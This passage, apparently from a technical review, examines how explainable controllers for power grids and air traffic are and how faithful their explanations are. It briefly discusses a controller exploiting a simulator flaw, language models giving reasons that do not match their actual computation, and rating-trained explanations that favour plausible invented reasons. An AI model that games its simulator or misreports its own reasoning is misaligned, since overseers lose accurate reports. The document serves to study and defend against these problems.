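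Rahman and colleagues grouped the entries by experience level into novice (less than a year), intermediate (one to four years), and expert. For each level, they drew a network of the parameters, with stronger links between parameters that occurred together more often, and used an algorithm to look for clusters.

The algorithm found nearly the same three groups at every level of experience, out of about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to divide the 27 parameters. One group steers and transports the beam, another sets its energy and compression, and the third contains everything else. The groups scored between 0.31 and 0.37 on modularity, a measure on which 0 means no better than chance and researchers usually call anything above 0.3 strong. Experience mainly changed the structure inside the groups. The parameters moved closer together, and the change was larger between novices and intermediates than between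 intermediates and experts.

A display arranged by these groups might therefore suit both new and experienced operators. But the groups may reflect how engineers built the accelerator, or how the laboratory trains its staff, more than how operators think. Rahman and colleagues did not test whether operators who used the groups tuned the beam better.

### Two agents on one screen

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air navigation service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, develops programs that could propose instructions for aircraft. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Procter, De Ath and colleagues showed air traffic controllers two of these programs, Hawk and Falcon, running a simulated sector.

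Hawk follows rules and plans no further than its next instruction. Falcon optimises by looking for the most efficient route for each aircraft that enters the sector. It identifies the other aircraft that affect the new one, then the aircraft that affect those, and plans for all of them together.

After discussions with air traffic controllers, the team chose to display the agent's plan and the relevant aircraft, meaning those that limit what a selected aircraft can safely and efficiently do. Falcon's display drew the plan as lines on the map. Hawk has no longer-term plan to draw, so observers had to infer what it would do next from a list of recent instructions, which the screen showed for both agents. The air traffic controllers thought aloud as they watched.

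Seeing which aircraft Hawk had marked as relevant helped the air traffic controllers find its mistakes. In one case, Hawk marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The controllers noticed that the speed difference was only 12 knots, which closes the gap by one nautical mile every five minutes, and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. They could tell this without seeing its rules. In another case, they were baffled when Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that a competent person would already have returned to its own navigation, because nothing on the screen explained why.

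Falcon's display contained more information and was harder to use. The air traffic controllers valued seeing a complete plan for every aircraft, but one called it "a lot to interpret". Since Falcon plans for many aircraft jointly, a line on the map may make sense only in combination with several others, so a plan can be complicated even when it is described in familiar terms.

The display let operators judge whether an agent deserved their trust, and they often decided it did not. They compared its work with what they expected from a good colleague, and their opinion of it worsened each time it failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that people may understand an agent and consider it safe but still not trust it, because it falls short of their professional standards.

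The Bluebird comments give little support to Berning's expectation that greater transparency might let automation depart from human strategies and find better solutions. Experts who judge an agent by their own standards may also reject a good plan because it looks unprofessional. AlphaZero's bishop move, which seemed wasteful, would have looked that way to most chess players.

The study is preliminary. It does not report the number of participants, it presents comments instead of measurements, and it had no comparison group without the display. Neither agent is a learned neural controller. Hawk and Falcon both identify relevant aircraft as part of their own procedure, but a neural network has no such list, so designers would have to estimate one from attributions, with all the difficulties of that method. A plan is easier to obtain, because engineers can run the network forward in a simulator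 and draw the result.

### An agent that plans as air traffic controllers do

Other Bluebird researchers have designed Mallard, an agent whose decisions already consist of steps that air traffic controllers recognise (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026, *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*). It is intended for airspace where aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes with a parallel lane on each side.

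Every few seconds, Mallard simulates up to the next hour of traffic, including variations in wind, slow responses from pilots and a 15-minute loss of radio contact. If two aircraft would come too close, it classifies the conflict by their relative heading, their relative speed, and whether they are climbing, descending or level. These combine into 36 classes, each with its own ranked list of solutions. The general ranking is:

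1. Move both aircraft into side lanes.
2. Send one aircraft lower.
3. Send one aircraft higher.
4. Let the aircraft separate sideways, swap levels and return to their routes.
5. Match their speeds, with one following the other.

Mallard tries the first solution and simulates the whole sector again. If the change creates another conflict, Mallard tries to solve that too, up to three conflicts deep. If that fails, it goes back and tries the next solution. It accepts the first complete plan that is safe. If it finds none, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a person.

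For two aircraft flying towards each other, the first solution moves each into the lane on its own left. The lanes are 7 nautical miles apart, and aircraft on such routes stay within 1 mile of their lane, so the two stay at least the required 5 miles apart.

Each step in a plan has a condition that triggers it, an instruction, and a condition that shows it is complete. For example, an aircraft might return to its route once it is more than 5 miles to the side of another aircraft, instead of at a fixed time. If the wind delays the aircraft, the step happens later and the displayed plan remains correct.

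Mallard records each conflict, its class, the chosen solution and the resulting changes. This record gives the actual reason for the decision, so unlike a separately trained explanation, it cannot misrepresent the agent. But the reason will often be only that the solution was the first on the list to pass the simulation, even though one further down might have saved fuel.

Kent and colleagues propose two displays. One would let instructors and trainees replay the full record step by step. The other, for someone handling live traffic, would show only the planned routes, the instructions ready to issue and any conflicts. It would give the agent's reasons only on request, because showing them all the time would add to the workload.

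The evidence for Mallard is still limited. Air traffic controllers and instructors who went through its logic found it broadly familiar, and it resolved conflicts in a few simple scenarios. Mallard has not yet gone through Project Bluebird's full assessment, which is based on the training of human controllers, and nobody has tested the two displays. The design that makes Mallard clear also limits it to the manoeuvres in its library, and people would have to take over if a storm forced aircraft off their fixed routes.

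### Several plans to choose from

GridOptions, the advisory tool in TenneT's control room, offers operators a choice of plans. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe how the first version prepares for the next day on part of the 110-kilovolt grid, where it can reconfigure nine substations:

1. Estimate the line loadings for every permitted grid layout throughout the day, both with all equipment working and with any one element out of service.
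2. Keep layouts that stay within limits for long stretches.
3. Combine them into strategies, each of which specifies a layout for every time step.
4. Group similar strategies and keep a few from each group, usually 20 to 30 in all.
5. Recalculate these in the simulator that TenneT's operators already use, and display the results.

The third step has to weigh low loadings against simplicity, because operators prefer to switch rarely and to leave few substations split. GridOptions does not settle on one balance. It gives each change of layout a cost, finds the cheapest sequence for the day, and repeats this with many different weightings. In a simplified, invented example with only two objectives, the cost is

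w × (highest loading in %) + (1 − w) × (number of switching actions).

| Strategy | Highest loading | Switching actions | Cost if w = 0.1 | Cost if w = 0.3 | Cost if w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 0 | 9.8 | 29.4 | 68.6 |
| B | 88% | 2 | 10.6 | 27.8 | 62.2 |
| C | 84% | 6 | 13.8 | 29.4 | 60.6 |

Each strategy ranks first under one of the weightings, so all three are worth showing. An operator who distrusts tomorrow's wind forecast may want C's extra margin, while one with a repair crew at a substation may prefer A.

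The main screen is a table that shows the consequences of each strategy but gives no reasons. For each strategy and time step, it lists the highest loading with and without a failure, how many substations have to change and how many are split. Yellow and red mark high loadings. Operators can open a strategy to see individual lines and switches.

Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call this approach Evaluative AI. It gives people evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject, which they say makes people less likely to rely on the computer too much or too little. They also describe GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. However, its first version uses search and simulation and contains no trained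 neural network.

According to Viebahn and colleagues, fairly simple strategies often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%. But TenneT did not initially give operators new strategies every day, because the calculations took too long and operators would have had to study each unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before they dared to use it. Instead, the first deployment tested a fixed shortlist against each day's forecast, and the team planned to revise the list perhaps once a month, after going through new strategies with the operators. So operators still had to learn the plans in advance, even with a display designed around their needs.

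GridOptions is still limited in use. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that it covers eight substations and that its slow calculations restrict it to day-ahead planning. The thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (October 2025) describes the tool as in early development and says that operators consult it to compare its options with their own judgement.

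The thesis also describes problems with displays of future consequences. It reports on two half-shifts observed in a TenneT control room, during which an operator dealt with a line whose loading rose to 110% and then 120%, although the forecast showed no congestion. The operator used a simulator to test two ways of rerouting the power, and neither worked well enough. The forecasts ran only every one to three hours and did not give the causes of predicted problems, so operators had to work these out from the weather, maintenance schedules and electricity prices. They wanted reasons as well as consequences, though the reasons they lacked were about the grid, not the inside of a program.

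### How operators learn when to trust a tool

People often rely on tools they don't fully understand. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed training sessions and work in two British air traffic operations rooms, and talked with 12 air traffic controllers and with instructors. They wanted to know how people decide whether to trust the software they already have, such as programs that predict conflicts between aircraft.

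One air traffic controller said that at least half the conflicts one tool predicted were never real, and that the skill lay in picking out the false ones. Another considered a tool right about 90% of the time, and watched it more closely in situations where it had been wrong before. Procter and Rouncefield call these patterns "trust contours", because people trust the same tool more in some situations than in others. They also found that colleagues exchange tips, and that teams on different shifts use the same equipment differently.

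This supports the case for leaving a program's workings off the screen, since these people handle traffic safely with imperfect tools by knowing where the tools fail. But they learn this by seeing the same mistakes repeatedly, such as a false alert that appears every day. They don't learn it from a mistake that a neural controller makes once in five years, and retraining may move the controller's weak points to situations where nobody has learned to expect them. Procter and Rouncefield themselves say that operators will need explanations that help them connect an agent's behaviour to the circumstances.

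### A sensible plan with a faulty reason

A plan may look right today even though the controller chose it for a reason that will fail later. Suppose a neural controller has learned to split a substation at seven every morning. On working days the split relieves a heavily loaded line, so operators see good consequences and approve it. But the controller is responding to the time of day rather than the load, so it proposes the same split on a public holiday, when the line doesn't need relief and the split only leaves the grid less able to withstand a failure.

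Supporters of plan displays can reply that operators check every plan against current conditions. On the holiday, the screen would show a lightly loaded line and a weaker grid, so the operator could reject the split without learning about the clock. Operators would still need this check if they knew the controller's reason, because a sound reason can produce a bad plan when a sensor fails.

The reply holds only if operators are still checking the proposals. After a year of good proposals at seven o'clock, many would have learned to relax and would approve the next one at a glance, even though experience is also how people learn where to be careful.

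The display also has to show the harm. The disconnected-lines trick used by Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller would look excellent on a display that predicted consequences with the same simulator the trick exploits. Recalculating each plan in a separate simulator, as GridOptions does, should expose such a trick, but it cannot reveal anything that both simulators get wrong. Kent and colleagues similarly acknowledge that errors in Mallard's simulated airspace would carry over into its decisions.

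An engineer who examined the controller's attributions before the holiday might have noticed that it gave more weight to the hour than to the load. The operators could have found this out only on the holiday itself, from a plan that looked almost the same as the one they had approved the morning before.

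## Whether an explanation matches what the controller does

An engineer who uses attributions to find out whether a controller responds to the load or to the clock needs them to match what the controller does, a property researchers call fidelity or faithfulness. Researchers measure it in several ways, and an explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Actions, returns and reasons

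The simplest measure is agreement on actions. *ReShap* (2026), which builds readable surrogates for game-playing controllers, defines it as

F = (1/|S|) Σ 1{π̂(s) = π(s)},

where π is the controller, π̂ is the surrogate and S is a set of test states. Each state counts as 1 if both choose the same action and 0 otherwise, so F is the share of states in which they agree. The score depends heavily on which states go into S. If a grid controller leaves the grid alone in 95% of them, a surrogate that never switches anything scores 95%.

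Closeness of return compares how well the surrogate and the controller do when each runs the system. A surrogate can achieve a good return without agreeing closely with the controller. For example, Dmitruka and Freivalds's grid tree often disagreed with its teacher but outlasted it.

Dispoto and colleagues link the two measures with a formula. For rewards between 0 and 1, the surrogate's return minus the teacher's is at least

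A − γD² / (2(1 − γ)³).

A is the surrogate's average advantage in the states that the teacher visits, which is usually negative. D is the largest difference between the surrogate's and the teacher's action probabilities in any state. If γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100 and the factor in front of D² is 495,000. D would have to be below about 0.0014 for the second term to subtract less than one point. The formula gives the training algorithm a sensible target, but it guarantees almost nothing about a finished surrogate.

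The strictest measure is whether the surrogate relies on the same inputs and internal steps as the controller. A surrogate can fail this test completely while choosing the same actions and earning the same return. For example, a line might have a meter at each end, with both showing the same loading as long as they work. The controller splits a substation when the loading on meter A passes 0.9, and the surrogate does the same using meter B. Comparing their actions or returns cannot reveal this difference while both meters work. If meter A fails and reads zero, the controller does not respond to an overload, but the surrogate still proposes the split. An engineer who had studied the surrogate would have been concerned about meter B failing, when the controller depends on meter A.

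Dispoto and colleagues' trading experiment may be a real case of this. Importance scores for their teacher were spread over most of its inputs, including times, prices and volumes. The linear surrogate simply bought if the orders to buy at the best price outnumbered the orders to sell, and otherwise sold short. They call its returns satisfactory and conclude that it reveals the teacher's behaviour. But the returns may only show that a two-input rule captures most of the available profit, especially as trading in their simulation was free. The grid tree is a clearer example, because it relied on connections where its teacher relied on line loadings.

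Two programs can also use the same inputs in different ways. One might search ahead to find a switching action, while the other looks up the same action in a table. The difference matters to an engineer who wants to know how the controller will behave after the company builds a new line, because the search may still work when the table has no suitable entry.

### How small disagreements build up

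Even a surrogate that agrees with the controller 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of making no errors in 100 steps, if its errors are independent. On a grid with five-minute steps, 100 steps take a little over eight hours. On the same assumption, the grid tree, with its agreement of 78.3%, would have about a 9% chance of matching the teacher for ten stressed steps in a row.

Many of these errors do no harm. The damage depends on whether the surrogate can get back to familiar states afterwards. Suppose it has a 1% chance of error at each step until its first error, and then gets every remaining step wrong. It will get an average of 37 steps wrong out of 100, and 114 out of 200. If it instead recovers immediately after each error, those averages fall to one and two.

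Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general result. Suppose a student disagrees with its teacher with probability ε in the states that the teacher visits, and no step can cost more than 1. Over T steps, the student's total cost can exceed the teacher's by up to

T²ε.

Some problems really do produce this quadratic growth, so a better guarantee needs further assumptions or a different way of training.

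Their paper introduced DAgger, which has the teacher label the states that the student reaches. The extra cost is then at most about

uTε,

plus a constant. Here ε is the lowest error rate that any single student of the chosen type could achieve on the collected states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The guarantee has several conditions:

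- The teacher has to be available throughout training.
- The teacher has to be able to recover from the student's errors. Otherwise u may grow with T, and the guarantee is no better than before.
- The training method has to do nearly as well, on average, as the best single student anyone could have picked with hindsight.
- The number of training rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to uT.

The second condition is hard to meet in power grids, because even a perfect teacher cannot undo a blackout. One wrong switch may lose all the remaining steps, so u can be as large as T. VIPER's extra weight on dangerous states is a reasonable response. The third condition is a problem for decision trees, because the proof relies on a smoother kind of learning than CART's search, which picks one test at a time.

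In practice, relabelling can work well with few rounds. Ross and colleagues trained a simple linear controller to steer a kart in a racing game by imitating a person. When trained only on the person's laps, the controller did not improve with more data, because the laps were much alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In a Super Mario game, a student trained only on its teacher's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the teacher always jumped well before reaching them and the training data had no examples of what to do next to one.

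When engineers use a surrogate to explain a controller, they should measure agreement between the two in the states that the surrogate reaches as well as those that the controller reaches. A surrogate can agree closely with the controller on the controller's own records and still drive the system to entirely different states.

### Testing attributions on video games

An attribution produces no actions, so engineers cannot run it and compare its actions with the controller's. In games, it usually takes the form of a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most affect the program's decision. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers had used such maps. Of the 46 claims they found in 11 papers, only three had any evidence beyond the maps. Some of the 46 were impossible to test, such as the claim that a program had "misunderstood"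 a diver as an enemy.

They then tested three claims using versions of two Atari games in which they could change the game itself, not just the pixels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a wall of bricks and can score quickly by opening a tunnel through it. Saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel, which suggests that the program aims at it. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. The highlight faded when they moved the bricks left and grew stronger when they moved them right.

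In Amidar, a game in which the player covers a maze while avoiding enemies, the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. These changes worsened the program's performance by different amounts but hardly altered the maps. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were only 0.04 to 0.27. They also moved enemies closer to the player and farther away to test whether the program gave more weight to nearby enemies. The correlation between distance and saliency was close to zero for all five enemies.

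These tests are strong evidence against inferring a program's strategy from a map, though they covered only two games and one kind of network. They are weaker evidence that the maps were wrong. In Breakout, the program may never have learned to aim at tunnels in general, and the map may have correctly shown that bricks on one side of the screen mattered. In Amidar, changing the score did change the program's play, so the map had highlighted an input the program used. An engineer could have learned from this that the controller depended on something it should have ignored. Atrey and colleagues accept this use of maps, as a source of ideas to test by experiment.

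*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) argues that research on explaining game-playing programs still lacks cases where the correct explanation is known. It proposes a simulated Atari console as a test case, since every internal step of the console is known.

### Whether the explanation depends on the network at all

A more basic check is to damage the network and see whether its explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this with image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one test, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it had to memorise them, and compared its saliency maps with those of a normally trained network.

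When the weights were made random, maps based on plain gradients changed, as they should, but those from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. Some other methods gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, still showed a recognisable bird after much of the network was random, although the signs of its scores no longer matched the originals.

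Adebayo and colleagues showed that a convincing picture is weak evidence that an explanation matches what a network does. Their conclusions about particular methods are less certain, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and tasks. It used pictures with more than one object and trained networks to respond to different objects. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test.

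Researchers have since applied similar checks to controllers. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) compared a controller for an industrial compressed-air system at two stages of training. After five rounds of training, the setting of one compressor had the largest Shapley values. In the well-trained controller, the air pressure and the first demand forecast mattered more. The study concludes that explanations are informative only once a controller is reasonably good. But an accurate explanation of a bad controller should look strange, and an engineer would want to see it before the controller runs a plant.

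Passing such a check shows only that an explanation depends on what the network learned. It may still describe that learning wrongly.

### A theorem against Shapley values

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some feature attribution methods cannot reliably be used to predict what would happen if an input changed, though people often use them for this. The result covers methods that are complete and linear, including Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear, roughly, if an input that does not interact with any others gets the score it would have alone.

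The problem is easiest to see with a single input, where completeness alone fixes the score. Suppose three controllers rate a switching action according to the loading of one line, which is now 0.90:

| Controller | Rating at 0.85 | Rating at 0.90 | Rating at 0.95 | Average rating | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 | +3 |
| Flat | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Falling | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | +3 |

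All three have the same average because their ratings differ elsewhere. An operator who sees +3 may conclude that a heavier loading would make the controller more likely to switch, but this is true of only one of the three.

Bilodeau and colleagues ask how well a user could tell, say, a rising model from a falling one. The user needs to be right about both kinds. A user who always answers "rising" is right about every rising model and wrong about every falling one, and random guessing can improve accuracy on one kind only by reducing it on the other. For networks flexible enough to behave one way near the present state and another way far from it, no rule based on these attributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in theory for a family of simple models and in tests on eight standard datasets.

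Despite the theorem, Shapley values divide the difference from the average as intended, and they work as people expect when the model is linear. A gradient gives the right direction for a very small change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with different inputs, which engineers can easily do with a controller they have in a simulator. For example, the Shapley values for Kim and colleagues' pumps showed which tank's error mattered most to each pump, but an engineer would need to vary that error to learn whether a larger one raises or lowers the voltage.

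*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) shows a similar weakness in a language model. It compares Shapley-based scores for 116 internal features with the effects of changing each feature separately. The correlation was about 0.26 for the size of the effects and close to zero for their direction. The weights of a simple linear classifier correlated better with direction, at 0.41.

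Correlated inputs are another problem, and a power grid has many of them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring inputs separately fails even for very simple functions if one group of inputs is correlated, and proposes scoring whole groups instead. A grid engineer might score all the lines into a city together, since their loadings rise and fall with the city's demand.

### Newer tests, and why they disagree

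According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers usually test an explanation by removing the inputs or moments it marks as critical and measuring how much worse the controller performs. They may also remove everything else and check that the controller still performs well. The two tests can rank explanations in opposite orders.

Suppose a controller gives a switching action 10 points if either of two meters shows an overload, plus 3 points during the evening peak. When both meters show an overload during the peak, the action scores 13. One explanation lists meter A as the most important input, and another lists the hour. Removing meter A changes nothing, because meter B still shows the overload, while removing the hour lowers the score by 3, so a test that removes the listed input favours the second explanation. The opposite test, which keeps only the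 listed input, favours the first, because meter A alone preserves 10 points and the hour alone preserves 3.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) studies reversals of this kind and treats them as a practical problem for developers and auditors. A developer could choose whichever measure favours their own method. Some measures are also too easy to pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that one only checks whether the scores add up correctly, which they always do for complete methods. All three controllers in the table above would score perfectly on this measure.

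An explanation should also match the controller's behavior over time. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) tests explanations of robot controllers that work from camera images and written instructions. It removes blocks of the input, runs the robot again from the same starting point, and checks whether the robot still completes its task. Attributions based on the outcome of the whole task did better than those based on how the next action changes. This supports the view that methods designed for single predictions miss part of what matters in a closed loop.

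The method scored 0.81 when the test removed the most important blocks, but only 0.10 when it kept only those blocks. It was good at finding inputs the robot needed, but those inputs were seldom enough for the robot to succeed. An operator therefore can't assume that a short list of important inputs includes everything the controller needs.

Removing inputs can also produce states that never occurred in the network's training, like the grid that was missing 10 megawatts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by defining an attribution as faithful only relative to a stated set of changes. The attribution must predict the effects of those changes within a stated tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for them. For a grid, the set might be changes in demand of up to 50 megawatts, with all the line loadings recalculated to match. An explanation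 that met this definition would be reliable for those changes but might fail for others, such as a broken meter.

### Many explanations fit the same behaviour

Even a perfect match between an explanation and a controller's behaviour does not establish why the controller behaves as it does. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) found this with neural networks that plan delivery routes. Altering the single stop that an attribution method ranked highest changed the network's decision about half the time. Three methods did almost equally well on this test but highlighted different kinds of input. A dispatcher who saw only one method's explanation would get a clear answer that another, equally well-tested method would contradict.

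Cost functions have the same problem. Suppose a controller has learned the best policy for a reward R. Now choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and change the reward to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

When we add up the discounted rewards over a long run, the Φ terms from successive steps cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. This is the same for every policy, so the best policy for R is also the best for R′. If Φ is 10 for each disconnected line, R′ adds almost 10 points when the controller opens a line and subtracts 10 when it closes one. An engineer who inferred R′ from the controller's behaviour might think that disconnecting lines is one of its objectives, although R may not depend on whether lines are connected.

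Porcari and colleagues reduce this freedom by allowing only costs of one form. With enough data, their estimates approach the true weights, provided that the controller really does minimise a cost of that form over the period they assume. Their short-sighted controller looked only five steps ahead instead of over the assumed period, and the best-fitting weights ranked its two variables in the wrong order. Porcari and colleagues regard the better fit as a more accurate description of what the controller optimises. It summarises the behaviour better, but the program contains the original weights and a five-step horizon. An engineer who wanted to correct the behaviour would need to know about the horizon.

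More data helps to choose between competing explanations only if it includes situations in which they predict different actions. Simple rules are easier to read and check, but the simplest explanation isn't necessarily the correct one, because there is no particular reason to expect a neural network to have learned the simplest rule.

### What interventions add

Interventions can create situations that ordinary records lack. For example, if both meters on a grid are working, years of data won't show which one the controller uses, but an engineer can find out in one step by setting one meter's reading to zero in a simulator.

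Atrey and colleagues suggest writing each claim so that an experiment can refute it. The claim should name the highlighted inputs, what the program has supposedly learned and the behaviour that should result. For the controller that splits a substation every morning, an engineer might claim that it has learned to relieve a heavily loaded line. It should then leave the substation alone when the engineer lowers demand at seven o'clock, and split it when the usual morning demand occurs at noon. A controller that follows the clock would instead split the substation at seven and leave it alone at noon.

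Changing one input at a time can miss a dependency. In the example where either meter is enough, removing only A or only B has no effect, although the controller needs one of them. Engineers therefore have to change some inputs together, but with thousands of measurements they cannot try every combination. They can use attribution to help choose which combinations to try.

Researchers can test claims about a network's internal steps by intervening inside it, as in concept amplification and Bush and colleagues' redirection of Sokoban plans. This gives better evidence than a surrogate's agreement with the controller, because it shows that altering the supposed reason alters the action.

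In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose to judge explanations by whether they help with repairs. They would give a faulty controller to a language model that writes code, let it use one explanation method to find the fault, and measure how well the repaired controller performs. They have not yet reported results. The comparison will need to include repairs made without any explanation, since a capable language model may find many faults by itself.

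### Reasons written by language models

Readers can miss errors in a written explanation because it is easy to read. Kim and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both use a language model to put the results of other tools into words. Software can check the numbers in such a text against the tool's output, but it cannot check a sentence the language model adds about why a pump slowed down. That sentence will probably sound right, because language models are trained on a lot of text about pumps. But it may be true of pumps in general without being true of this controller.

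*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) makes a similar distinction for language models that answer questions from documents and cite them. A citation is correct if the document supports the answer, but it is faithful only if the document helped to produce it. In a plant, a language model might propose closing a valve because that usually came next in similar logs, and then cite a page of the manual that recommends it. An operator who looks up the page will find that the citation is correct, but can't tell from this what the model will do when the logs and the manual disagree.

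When a language model runs a plant itself, the reasons it gives for an action don't necessarily describe the calculation behind it. The model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, and nothing in this process forces the words to match that calculation. Its reasons may still seem more trustworthy than a surrogate's, because the same model produces both the action and the reason. A reason written after the action cannot have caused it. Reasoning written beforehand can affect the action, because the model takes in its own earlier text as it continues, but the other inputs may have already settled the action, in which case the reasoning merely fits it.

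Engineers can use a simulator to test whether the written reasoning matches what the controller does. They can edit the reasoning, for example by changing "the pressure is high" to "the pressure is normal", and have the model continue from there. If the action stays the same, the statement about pressure probably had little influence on it. They can also change an input that the reasoning never mentions, such as the hour. If the action changes and the reasoning still refers only to pressure, it omits a cause. The tests need to include emergencies, because reasoning that passes both tests in routine situations can still be misleading in an emergency.

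Training a model to write explanations that operators rate highly can make those explanations less truthful. Operators can judge whether a reason is clear and fits what they know about the plant, but they usually cannot tell whether it is what actually led to the controller's action. Training on their ratings would therefore reward a sensible invented reason over an odd but true one, such as that the action depended on the time of day.

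## Whether explanations stay readable for large systems

An explanation can match a controller perfectly and still be too long to use. A printout of every weight in a neural network is an accurate account of its policy, but no operator could read it. Accurate explanations tend to get longer as a system grows, because a larger system has more inputs, more possible actions and more interacting parts, and its actions often take longer to have an effect.

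### How a grid's complexity grows

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, developed a set of standard test grids with several grid operators. They come in three sizes:

| Substations | Lines | Generators | Consumers | Topology actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 20 | 6 | 11 | 209 |
| 36 | 59 | 22 | 37 | 66,978 |
| 118 | 186 | 62 | up to 99 | up to 73,357 |

The number of possible actions grows quickly because each element at a substation can connect to either of two busbars. With n elements there are 2ⁿ arrangements, but swapping the two busbars changes nothing electrically, so only 2ⁿ⁻¹ are distinct. A substation with 10 elements has 512 distinct arrangements, and two such substations have 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations.

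Some of these arrangements are illegal because they leave generators or consumers on a busbar with no line. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of illegal arrangements as 2ᵐ − 1 for a substation with m generators and consumers. If three of the 10 elements are generators or consumers, only seven of the 512 arrangements are removed. De Mol and colleagues also tried excluding arrangements in which a busbar depends on a single line, which removes another 56 and leaves 449.

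A controller that changes one substation at a time has far fewer actions than the grid has layouts, because the number of actions is a sum over the substations and the number of layouts is a product. On the 14-substation grid, de Mol and colleagues count 178 actions but about 390 billion layouts. To explain one action, software has to compare it with 177 others and with doing nothing, but a description of the whole policy has to hold in any layout the grid might reach. The number of possible plans also grows quickly with their length, since 178 actions make about 5.6 million sequences of three.

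The number of possible actions on a grid depends more on the size of its largest substation than on how many substations it has. Marchesini and colleagues note that a single substation on their bigger grids can have over 65,000 arrangements, which would be nearly all the actions on the 36-substation grid. The 118-substation grid has more than three times as many substations but only about 10% more actions.

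### When rules stop being readable

A decision tree with at most d questions on any path can have up to 2ᵈ leaves, so four questions allow 16 and ten allow 1,024. The tree that Dmitruka and Freivalds distilled for 14 substations has only 100 leaves, but its longest path has 18 questions. A tree also needs at least one leaf for each action it can choose. The neural network they distilled it from used 149 different actions in stressed states, so the tree had to drop at least 49. This did little harm because two actions dominated, but a controller that relies on more actions would need a bigger tree.

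Large grids also have many inputs that rise and fall together. A tree may test one line's loading on one branch and a neighbouring line's on another only because each separated the training examples slightly better there. A reader could waste time looking for a deeper reason. Averaging many trees makes the result depend less on these chance differences, but it leaves much more to read. Dmitruka and Freivalds's forest has 100 trees with about 950 leaves each.

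*Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) lists other things that make rules hard to follow, including how many inputs the rules mention, how much they overlap and how many conditions each one contains.

Few studies have measured how much explanation people can handle. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote sets of 2, 5 or 10 rules about the diets and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether a change in one observation would affect the answer. Each extra rule added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly. In a separate experiment, each newly defined concept added about six seconds. Neither significantly affected accuracy. Questions about a changed observation were the hardest. In the experiment on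 the number of rules, they took 14 to 21 seconds longer than predictions, and people got more of them wrong.

These results don't establish a maximum size, because Lage and colleagues tested nothing longer than ten rules. They also excluded more than half of their 900 recruits, mostly for failing practice questions, so the results may overstate how easy the rules are to understand. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) limited participants to trees of depth four to keep the mental load down. This limit was a design choice based on pilot studies, which found four levels sufficient for most behaviour in two test domains.

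Replacing ten line loadings with a single concept, such as "the northern corridor is congested", makes a grid rule shorter, but it may not save operators any reading time unless they already use the term.

### Leaving things out

The simplest remedy is to give the controller fewer actions. Marchesini and colleagues ran simulations for 72 hours, ranked actions by how long the grid survived with them, and made shortlists, the smallest with 50 actions. On the 118-substation grid, that is less than 0.1% of the full set. An explanation then has few alternatives to cover, but a shortlist may lack an arrangement that is useful only in a rare emergency. Zetto and colleagues found evidence of this problem even on a 14-substation grid. Their controller learned fastest and most steadily with 203 actions and did worse with sets of 142 and 82. They think the smaller sets lacked unusual arrangements that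 the grid needs in extreme congestion.

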